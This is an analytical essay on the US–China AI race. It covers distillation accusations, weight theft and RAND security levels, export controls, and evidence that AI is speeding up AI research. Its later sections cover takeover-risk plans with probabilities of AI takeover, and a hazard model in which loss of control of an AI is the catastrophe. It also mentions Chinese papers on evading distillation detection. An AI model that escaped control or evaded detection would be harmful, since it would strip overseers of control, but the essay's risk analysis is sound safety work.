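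The accusations continued through the year. After Kimi K3 appeared in July, US officials accused Moonshot of copying American models. Researchers interviewed for *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to a lack of evidence, and some credited the model's own technical innovations. In September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA named six Chinese companies in an advisory. At the end of that month, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

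The Chinese government has responded on the industry's behalf. In July the commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but argued that the practice is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. In September it called distillation a neutral technique, accused Washington of double standards and threatened countermeasures, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in Chinese state media. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* notes that the September response did not address any of the allegations against particular companies.

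Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* provides independent evidence of intent. It finds published Chinese papers on distilling the reasoning of frontier models, including some on avoiding detection. These papers make a blanket denial hard to believe, though they don't show how much any commercial model gained from distillation.

### How much of China's progress distillation explains

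The September advisory describes distillation as the core of how the six companies build models. Most independent specialists think it matters less than that.

Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, gives the most concrete estimate in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens (word fragments) per exchange, so the Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns together would have yielded 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3 used 20 billion tokens for the stage of post-training in which a model learns from example answers, so the two campaigns could have supplied that stage many times over. Lambert thinks they could meaningfully improve a model. By the same assumptions, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to at most four billion tokens, and Lambert expects them to have a negligible effect on its next model. He doubts that anyone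 can convert the benefit of distillation into months of lag.

One reason for doubt is that copied answers help mainly at the start of post-training. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that the largest gains now come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where a model learns from its own attempts and another model's answers are of little use. The essay adds that DeepSeek trained one version of its R1 model to reason without using copied examples, though less efficiently. Chinese companies could also pay domestic experts to write examples, as American companies already do. If this is right, cutting off distillation would raise the follower's costs and delay some skills, but wouldn't stop its progress.

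Toner argues that distillation clearly helps Chinese companies keep up but is unlikely to be the main reason they do. Anthropic goes further, writing that these companies' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. Anthropic has seen data that outsiders have not, but it also competes with these companies.

Benchmarks may exaggerate what distillation achieves. A White House memo of 23 April 2026 stated that distilled models match the originals on selected tests but lack their full performance. That would be consistent with the wider gap on private benchmarks. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) disputes this, citing the cyber skills of GLM 5.1, a Chinese open-weight model.

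Companies can make distillation harder by checking customers' identities, sharing information about suspicious accounts and hiding the model's reasoning. Toner warns that stricter filters also block legitimate customers. Lambert thinks stopping distillation completely is almost impossible while a company sells direct access to its model, and he expects chip controls to do more. A company could offer its best model only inside its own products or keep it in-house, but it would lose revenue.

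The two policies interact because tighter chip controls make distillation more appealing. A developer with too few chips can buy or steal answers from a rival's model instead of generating them on its own hardware. Anthropic replies that large-scale distillation also needs chips. Collecting the answers takes few chips, but training on them and running the reinforcement learning that follows takes many.

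### Stolen weights and stolen ideas

Stealing a model's weights copies the whole model, which distillation cannot do. Toner estimates that the file for a leading model is several terabytes, which is hard but possible to smuggle out over a network. The thief gets the model's capabilities without needing a research team, spending months on the work or paying for training, and can modify the model or build on it.

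If Birch, the follower in the earlier example, steals Aster's best weights and has enough chips to run them, its nine-point gap and twelve-month catch-up time both fall to zero. If Aster has not released the stolen model, Birch is also ahead of every model on public sale. Aster can reopen a lead with its next model because it still has methods that Birch lacks. But Birch now starts from an equally capable model, so a pause that seemed safe for twelve months immediately becomes unsafe, and Aster may not know it.

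None of the thefts that Toner describes involved a frontier model's weights. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of stealing confidential files, many of them about the company's AI chips. That April, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers.

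Research ideas are harder to guard than model weights. A company can keep weights in a few well-defended places, but RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that ideas are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and that a short conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of them. The study lists 44 ways to steal such ideas.

### Security levels and the time they take

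*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research institute RAND, defines five security levels by the attacker each should stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 professionals who attack whatever is easiest, and SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 should stop the routine operations of capable states, and SL5 should stop a leading state that has made stealing the weights a top priority.

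Companies don't publish their security levels. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker guesses that most frontier developers have just finished SL2 and are moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps doing some SL4 work. If that is right, most of them could not count on stopping a determined state.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), first issued in March 2026, aims to reach the highest level of security in 2028 or 2029. It starts with buildings, hardware and staff because these need the longest planning. The target is one to three years away from late 2026, while recent estimates put the American lead over China at less than a year. Today's best model will therefore be obsolete before its defences are complete.

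The work is still worthwhile because the same facility will protect later models too. But it needs to be ready before the first model whose theft a developer must prevent. A company that waits until it has such a model could use up its whole lead before the defences are ready. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to start early.

Security also slows the leader down. Isolated networks and access limits make experiments slower, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* treats keeping researchers productive as one of the main difficulties of SL5. There is no published measurement of the slowdown, but a rough calculation suggests how much would be acceptable. If SL5 slows research by 10 percent, the leader loses 1.2 months of progress a year. Where a theft would wipe out a six-month lead, that loss is worthwhile if the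 security cuts the yearly chance of theft by more than 20 percentage points (1.2 ÷ 6). At a 30 percent slowdown the threshold is 60 points, and few threats would justify slowing research that much. This calculation counts only the lost lead. A thief could also use the stolen model to do harm, which justifies accepting a larger slowdown.

Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from checking developers' work. Toner argues that secrecy and openness conflict less than companies may suggest. Governments and the public mostly need test results, the goals that developers train their models to pursue, the reasoning behind safety decisions and data on how much AI is speeding up research. Little of this would help a rival build a model.

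### Anthropic's case for a lead of 12 to 24 months

In its *2028* paper of May 2026, Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China if they act soon. It describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, governments have stopped most chip smuggling, closed the rental loophole, tightened controls on chipmaking equipment and curbed distillation. China won't match the capabilities of that year's new American models until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use the time to set rules for AI and strengthen their computer networks. In the other, the loopholes stay open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China then gains an advantage by adopting AI faster and selling it more cheaply abroad.

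Anthropic bases its argument on compute. It accepts that Chinese developers have excellent researchers, plenty of data and cheap energy, but thinks they lack the chips to keep up without smuggling, foreign data centres and distillation. It cites an executive at a Chinese cloud company who called the effect of access to restricted American chips "huge, really huge". It also cites a study estimating that the United States would have about 11 times China's compute if controls tighten. Epoch AI's estimates of compute shares, based on customs data, already imply a ratio of about seven, though the two methods may not be comparable.

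Anthropic doesn't show how these policies add up to 12 to 24 months, but we can at least use the example of Aster and Birch to test what that number would require. In that example, the lead holds steady at six months, and four-fifths of Birch's progress comes from diffusion. The table shows the lead in months if someone blocks part of that diffusion and both developers otherwise carry on as before.

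| Diffusion blocked | Lead after one year | Lead after two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 |
| Half | 9.3 | 10.8 |
| Three-quarters | 11.9 | 15.9 |
| All | 15.6 | 25.2 |

Even if half of all diffusion is blocked, the lead is still under 12 months after two years. If chip controls also halve Birch's own research, the lead just reaches 12 months. A 24-month lead by 2028 would require blocking almost all diffusion. Anthropic's proposals cover distillation and chips, but leave Birch free to read papers, hire people and build on open-weight models.

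These results depend on the split between research and diffusion, which is invented. If Chinese developers do more of the work themselves, blocking diffusion slows them less and restricting chips slows them more. On this rough test, the lower end of Anthropic's range looks possible with strict enforcement, but the upper end looks unlikely unless something else also slows China or speeds up the leader.

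### The case against

Evidence that the export controls work is weak so far. They have been in force since October 2022, yet Chinese models were seven months behind on average from 2023 to 2025 and about five months behind in summer 2026. Supporters can reply that the lead would have vanished without the controls, or that smuggling and distillation hid their effect. Both replies are plausible, so it is hard to judge the policy by the length of the lead.

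Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes the paper's assumptions in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He warns that controls may speed up China's development of its own advanced chips and shift supply chains in ways that protect it from later controls. He argues that they also hurt the prospects for cooperation on safety, including any agreement that relies on monitoring devices built into chips. He expects AI to spread through economies and militaries so slowly that a short lead in models matters less than Anthropic thinks.

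Some evidence supports the effect on domestic chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei expects its AI chip sales to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. These customers help fund Huawei's next generation of chips and improve its software. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* finds that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them.

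Ending the controls might not reverse this. Anthropic points out that China's large chip programmes began years before the controls. When Washington lifted its restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip in July 2025, Beijing restricted imports of it. Huawei's growth also started from a low base, and the company could keep growing quickly while falling further behind Nvidia. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* projected Huawei's output at 5 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2025 and 2 percent in 2027, even on generous assumptions about production.

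The efficiency objection is harder to settle: scarcity gives Chinese developers a reason to find methods that need fewer chips, and Kimi K3 shows how close to the frontier they can get. Anthropic answers that better methods multiply the value of compute, so the side with more chips gains more from the same discovery. That holds when both sides have the method, but it doesn't help the leader while only the follower has it. A follower that stops publishing could extend that period.

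Much of the disagreement is about timing. If the most important AI systems arrive before 2030, the controls will limit China's compute during the years that matter, and its domestic chips will come too late. If the systems' effects take a decade or more, as Ding expects, China will have had time to develop the domestic chip industry that the controls helped create.

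## What a few months are worth when AI speeds up AI research

The value of a lead depends on how much progress the leader makes each month. Frontier developers now use their models to do part of the research for the next ones. If this makes research faster, a follower that stays six months behind falls further behind in capability.

### The research that models already do

Building a frontier model takes engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research, such as choosing experiments and interpreting the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's Claude models took over much of the engineering first. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

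Anthropic accepts that the eightfold figure overstates the gain, because it counts lines of code and not their value. Even so, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

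Models also run experiments. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it run 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast. In another trial, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open safety problem, whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

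Models are weaker at deciding what to work on. Anthropic reports that Claude still lags well behind people in choosing goals, although its judgement is improving. The company asked models to suggest a better next step at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour. Another Claude model judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the best model five months earlier. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

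Models therefore can't yet replace the people who direct the research, but they could still speed it up a lot because they are good at scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Anthropic argues that major new ideas in AI arrive years apart and that most progress in between comes from this kind of work.

### The same lead, a wider gap

METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Greenblatt (2025) writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, or seven months, but doubled every 135 days in 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November 2026.

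If the leader and the follower are on the same trend, the ratio between their time horizons is

2^(lead ÷ doubling time).

When time horizons doubled every seven months, a developer with a seven-month lead had a model with twice the horizon of its follower's. Now that they double every 3.6 months, the same lead gives a horizon about 3.85 times as long. The longest horizon that METR reported for a public model in November was 27 hours. A follower seven months behind would have a horizon of 13.5 hours at the old pace and 7 hours at the new one. At the old pace, a 3.85-fold advantage would have required a lead of 13.6 months, almost twice as long.

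The doubling time is the more reliable part of this calculation. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The same multiple can also be harder to achieve at longer horizons. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

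A wider gap on tests may also matter less in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

If research runs five times as fast, six months produces as much progress as 30 months did at the old pace. Epoch AI measured frontier progress at 14 ECI points a year, so 30 months is worth 35 points. That is close to the gap between the original GPT-4, which Epoch AI scores at 125.8, and Claude Fable 5, released more than three years later.

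The lead in months is slow to reflect such a change. Suppose Aster, the leader in the earlier example, automates much of its research and starts gaining 7.5 points a month instead of 1.5. Birch continues at 1.5 points a month for six months, until it reaches 159, the score Aster had when its research sped up. The table shows three ways the race could continue.

| After Birch reaches 159 | Gap at the start | Gap after 6 months | Gap after 12 months | Lead after 12 months |
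|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birch does not speed up | 9 points | 45 points | 81 points | 10.8 months |
| Birch speeds up as Aster did | 9 points | 45 points | 45 points | 6 months |
| Birch speeds up and Aster returns to its old pace | 9 points | 45 points | 9 points | 6 months |

After six months the gap is five times as wide, but the lead is still six months, because Aster was at Birch's new level six months ago. An analyst who tracked only the lead would see nothing unusual for half a year.

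### Evidence that progress has sped up

One well-documented acceleration happened before AI could do much research. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures but noted that they mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

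A second acceleration appears in OpenAI's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text before post-training. OpenAI published figures for 13 models, all measured on the same sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. At the new rate, the loss falls as much in six months as it did in three and a half years at the old rate.

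Something other than automated research may have caused the steep fall. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. If so, the fall reflects a backlog of research and should soon level off.

Loss also doesn't capture the effects of post-training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve but listed this among the points to weigh before using loss to limit progress. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). A follower could therefore match the leader's loss and still be far behind, or gain on the leader without any change in loss.

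### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from a small METR team that spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen people and examining data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were closer to 1.3 or 3.

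If AI research moves at 1.9 times its earlier pace, a six-month lead equals about eleven months of progress at the earlier pace. A 12-month lead, the lower end of Anthropic's scenario for 2028, would equal about 23 months. If research moves at only 1.3 times the earlier pace, a six-month lead equals less than eight months.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and that it tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. But outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could speed up other developers, but redacting evidence to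 protect its lead also makes the lead harder to measure.

The public data allow other explanations. The blogger nostalgebraist (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024) points out that each company's progress roughly doubled in speed once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Nobody credited OpenAI's speedup to AI agents, which were too weak at the time, so Anthropic's may be the same jump from reinforcement learning, a year later. dprkay (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026) finds that a one-off jump with the Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits METR's graph well.

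METR's own checks are consistent with these explanations. Its estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other developers, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. Still, the assessment is based on more than the graph, and the growth in Anthropic's coding output makes some speed-up from AI likely. The evidence supports a modest effect much better than it supports a full doubling caused by AI.

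### How computing power limits the speed-up

Doubling overall progress would require a far larger increase in what researchers get done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, attributes capability growth to larger training runs and better methods. If each used to supply half the growth and training runs keep growing at the old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

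Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, which gives

speed of improvement ∝ √(experiment compute × research labour).

With experiment compute unchanged, doubling the speed of research takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. The easiest discoveries also run out sooner when research moves faster. Cotra therefore estimates that AI now multiplies the labour of Anthropic's researchers by about ten, close to the twelvefold gain that staff informally report. The estimate comes from a model built on one uncertain measurement, so its match with the staff reports is only weak evidence for it.

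The AI Futures Project, which published the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, used a more detailed model of the same problem. In an extreme case, a developer with 1,000 times as much research talent, where each AI worker is as good as the best human researchers, progresses only 25 times as fast. The square-root rule gives a similar answer, about 32. Compute limits make the speed-up smaller than the number of AI workers suggests, but at 25 times the old pace, a six-month lead would still be worth more than twelve years of earlier progress.

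Sceptics think compute will limit progress much sooner. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that Anthropic's doubling rules out the strongest versions of this view, because extra labour has already produced a large speed-up. The doubling does not rule out a limit a little further on. For example, some new methods may work only at larger scales, and researchers could not find them without larger training runs. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but this claim is hard to assess because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

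### What the authors of *AI 2027* expected

In *AI 2027*, China stays three to six months behind the United States through 2028. The AI Futures Project explained this forecast mainly by compute. It estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of advanced AI chips and China 15 percent. It expected China to put two-thirds of its share into one national project, which would then have 10 percent of the world's compute, compared with 15 to 20 percent for the leading American company. Leaked methods and stolen model weights would also help China stay close.

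The scenario's forecast of the lag has been fairly accurate. Kimi K3's lag of about five months falls within the forecast range, though stricter estimates of six to nine months put China a little further behind. The scenario's explanation for the lag has held up less well, because China's chips are still scattered among many companies and there is no public record of anyone stealing a frontier model's weights. Chinese developers stayed close without these two advantages, which suggests that other forms of diffusion, or their own research, mattered more than expected.

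The same group thinks the American lead will depend on how strongly export controls are enforced. It expects a slight lead in 2027 to shrink almost to nothing by 2030 if enforcement is weak, and a large lead that lasts until 2035 or beyond if enforcement is strong.

In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) brought forward the group's forecasts of when AI will automate research. Over three months, Kokotajlo had moved his estimate for the automated coder milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland had moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. This milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Their reasons included time horizons that were doubling faster than they had thought. They also moved their dates for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks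 about a year and a half earlier.

Cotra argues that METR's findings at Anthropic point to much earlier dates than the group had projected. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, though this is at least as uncertain as METR's estimate. In that case the takeoff period, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that beats top experts in every field, could be shorter than China's present lag. An American developer might then finish the takeoff period before a Chinese developer starts it.

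### When the leader would pull away

A leader with more compute gains a larger advantage once models do the research. Unlike human staff, AI researchers can be added by adding chips, so chips supply both the labour and the experiments. Under the square-root rule, a leader with twice its follower's compute and equally good staff finds better methods 1.4 times as fast. If models of equal quality supply all the labour, it finds them twice as fast. The advantage is larger still if the leader's models are also better researchers.

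Secrecy matters at least as much. In the original example, Birch's own research added 0.3 points a month and diffusion closed about 13 percent of the gap each month. If Aster now gains 7.5 points a month while Birch's research and the diffusion rate stay the same, the gap settles at 54 points. That is six times the original nine points, but only 7.2 months of progress at Aster's new pace. If Aster also halves the diffusion rate, the gap settles at 108 points, a lead of 14.4 months. In this example, the lead in months depends mainly on diffusion, even though the speed of research mainly determines the gap in points.

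The AI Futures Project warns that very strict security would drive researchers away, which puts a practical limit on secrecy. Selling a model that is good at research also lets rivals use it for their own research, so a leader has another reason to keep its best models internal. A theft would also do more damage than before, since it would transfer a 45-point advantage instead of a nine-point one.

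If the leader runs into a limit on compute or exhausts the easy discoveries, the gap can close again, as in the last row of the table. The follower then has time to make the same fast progress, perhaps with fewer resources because it can learn from the leader's results. A limit that stops both developers at the same level would eventually eliminate the gap.

### Early signs

The most useful measurement would be the gap in points, using dated scores for both developers' internal models. Public scores could miss the start of a breakaway. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's progress, judged by public models alone, could look like a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change of pace. The acceleration is clear only when internal models are included.

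If a follower is on the same path as the leader, its progress should speed up later by about the length of its lag. If Anthropic's acceleration began in October 2025 and Chinese developers were five to nine months behind, theirs should have begun between March and July 2026. Kimi K3's sudden gain in July fits that timing, but one model isn't enough to show a trend. Several more Chinese releases at the faster pace would be good evidence that followers speed up too. If Chinese progress instead continued at its old rate through the first half of 2027 while American progress stayed fast, the lead would be growing.

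Developers could test for a compute limit by tracking labour and progress separately. By Cotra's rule, if AI multiplied researchers' labour by 40 instead of ten, methods should improve about twice as fast, before accounting for discoveries becoming harder. If staff reported such a gain but progress barely changed, compute or diminishing returns would be limiting the research. Tests of models' judgement also matter, because models that could design useful experiments would remove one of the main remaining limits on automation.

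Outside assessments may be too slow to catch any of this. In August Anthropic publicly put its speed-up from AI below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private central estimate was only just below two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR published that conclusion on 5 November, nearly four months after 15 July. That delay is most of the lead American developers had over Kimi K3, as measured by the ECI.

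## How long a leader can slow down before it is overtaken

A leader can use its lead to work on safety by slowing its capability research and making its models more reliable while the follower narrows the gap. How long it can do this before it is overtaken depends on how the follower has been keeping up, and can be longer or shorter than the lead itself.

### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner uses this idea to argue for much stricter security at American companies. He writes in the *Lock Down the Labs* chapter of Situational Awareness that a lead of one to two years in the race to superintelligence would give the United States a reasonable margin to get safety right, while a lead of one to two months would leave "no room at all". He suggests in another chapter that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it, for example by delaying for six months in the middle of the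 period when AI rapidly improves itself. Six months is a quarter of a two-year lead but three times a two-month one. Aschenbrenner does not estimate how much an extra month would improve safety.

Greenblatt (2025) quantifies this idea in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*. Each plan assumes a different amount of political will and therefore of time. The last two columns give Greenblatt's probabilities, as Charbel Raphael tabulates them in a comment on the AI Alignment Forum.

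| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety work | Chance of this scenario | Risk of AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Several countries, by agreement | 10 years | 5% | 7% |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | 10% | 13% |
| C | The leading company | 2 to 9 months | 25% | 20% |
| D | A small team inside a company | No set period | 45% | 45% |
| E | Almost nobody | No set period | 15% | 75% |

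Weighting each risk by the chance of its scenario gives an overall risk of about 38 percent. The risk falls by 25 percentage points between Plan D and Plan C but by only seven between Plan C and Plan B, which suggests that the first few months spent on safety reduce the risk most. But the plans differ in more than time, since a company willing to spend nine months on safety would probably also be more careful in other ways.

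Charbel Raphael objects that the one to three years in Plan B may not exist if China keeps racing. Greenblatt replied briefly, raising the possibility of sabotaging Chinese AI companies. Charbel Raphael then had Anthropic's Claude redo the risk estimate for Plan B, and the result was about 27 percent instead of 13 percent. Claude's estimate is weak evidence, but the objection is good. The American lead is probably six to nine months, so Plan B needs either a policy that lengthens the lead or a follower that takes much longer than that to catch up.

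Plan C has a similar problem. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, it assumes that a responsible company is in front and that its leadership would accept major sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a measurable lead over the other in the summer of 2026, so either would have lost first place almost immediately by slowing down alone. The United States could have slowed down for months without being overtaken, but only if all its leading companies slowed down together, and even nine months is less than the extra year or two that Amodei's pacing proposal would devote to safety.

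### A model of the takeoff period

Gan offers a way to calculate how long a leading country could slow down. The model covers the takeoff period, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering (capability F = 0) to AI that beats top experts in every field (F = 1). The main equations are

compute: K(t) = K₀e^(gt)

capability: dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

safety knowledge: dS/dt = σ × y(s)

hazard: λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S).

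Compute, K, doubles every six months. The leader spends a share x of it on capability research and a share s on safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. At full speed, x is 50 percent and s is 5 percent.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the speed of capability research as depending on compute and on the productivity of the AI models that help with it. This productivity rises tenfold over the takeoff period, so at full speed the first half of the capability scale takes about 15 months and the second half about three. Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so four times the compute only doubles the speed. Growing compute also offsets part of any slowdown. Gan calculates that halving the share of compute spent on research delays the end of the takeoff period only from month 18 to month 22.

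Safety knowledge, S, accumulates over time and makes every later model less dangerous. A year of safety research at the full-speed safety share cuts the later hazard to 36 percent of what it would have been. Extra spending has diminishing returns, so quadrupling the safety share makes S grow only 1.5 times as fast.

The hazard, λ, is the chance per month of a catastrophe, such as losing control of an AI system, given that none has happened yet. One part, h, comes from running a model at its present capability and accumulates for as long as the model runs. The other, k, comes from training a more capable model that may behave in unexpected ways, and accumulates with every gain in capability. A pause stops k from accumulating, but not h. If the hazard adds up to H over a period, the probability of a catastrophe in that period is 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives an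 H of 0.12 and a probability of about 11 percent. At full speed, H is 1.39 and the probability is 75 percent, and three-quarters of the total hazard arises in the last three months.

Most of these numbers are illustrative. Gan took the main ones from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 post that gives the 18-month takeoff period and the 75 percent risk "for the sake of example". The post also estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, but it shows no calculation for either figure. Gan uses a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time. The model is therefore useful for working out how a lead, a catch-up time and a slowdown are related, but its probabilities of catastrophe are not forecasts.

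### Why a halted leader stays ahead for longer than its lead

The follower's progress comes from its own research, which adds an amount a each month, and from knowledge diffusion, which closes a share δ of the remaining gap, G. In the simplest version of the model, a and δ are constant. If the leader halts, the gap shrinks at the follower's speed:

dG/dt = −(a + δG).

Starting from a gap of G₀, the solution is

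G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ.

The follower catches up when this reaches zero, after

T* = ln(1 + u)/δ months, where u = δG₀/a.

The number u is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research at the moment of the halt. If u is 4, the follower gains four points from diffusion for every point from its own research.

Before the halt, a follower that keeps pace is advancing at a + δG₀ a month, so the lead in months is G₀/(a + δG₀). Dividing the catch-up time by the lead gives

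T*/lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u.

For a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, this ratio must be 2, so u must be about 3.9 (4.9 × 1.59 ÷ 3.9 ≈ 2). Diffusion then accounts for u/(1 + u), or 80 percent, of the follower's progress and closes about 13 percent of the gap each month.

In the example of Aster and Birch, Birch slows from 1.5 points a month to 0.3 as diffusion fades. It averages 0.75 points a month over the catch-up, half its original speed, so it needs twice as long as the lead suggests.

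A follower that never depended on the leader would not slow down like this. The table applies the formula to a six-month lead.

| Share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6 months |
| 25% | 6.9 months |
| 50% | 8.3 months |
| 80% | 12.1 months |
| 90% | 15.4 months |

If Chinese developers mostly copy American models, the United States could therefore halt for longer without being overtaken, though people who make this accusation rarely mention that. The AI Futures Project uses the same reasoning to argue that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and fewer new methods to steal.

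### How far a leader can slow without halting

Suppose the leader keeps advancing at a steady speed ν. The gap then changes by ν − a − δG a month and moves towards

G* = (ν − a)/δ.

The leader never loses its lead if its slowed pace, ν, is at least as fast as the follower's own research, a. If the leader slows further, the follower eventually overtakes it, unless the leader finishes the takeoff period first. Birch's own research advances 0.3 points a month, so Aster could slow to that speed, a fifth of its old pace, and never lose first place.

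But it would lose much of its safety margin. The table shows what happens if Aster slows from its original 1.5 points a month while Birch keeps its pace.

| Aster's new speed | What happens to the nine-point gap | How long Aster could then halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points a month | Stays at 9 points | 12 months |
| 0.75 points a month | Shrinks towards 3.4 points | 6.8 months, once the gap has settled |
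| 0.3 points a month | Shrinks towards zero | Almost no time |
| 0.15 points a month | Birch overtakes after about 16 months | None |

At half speed, Aster stays ahead indefinitely, but the time it could later halt completely before being overtaken falls by almost half. A government therefore can't plan to use the same months for both a long slowdown and an emergency stop. If Aster halts completely instead of continuing at a tenth of its old speed, it is overtaken only about four months sooner.

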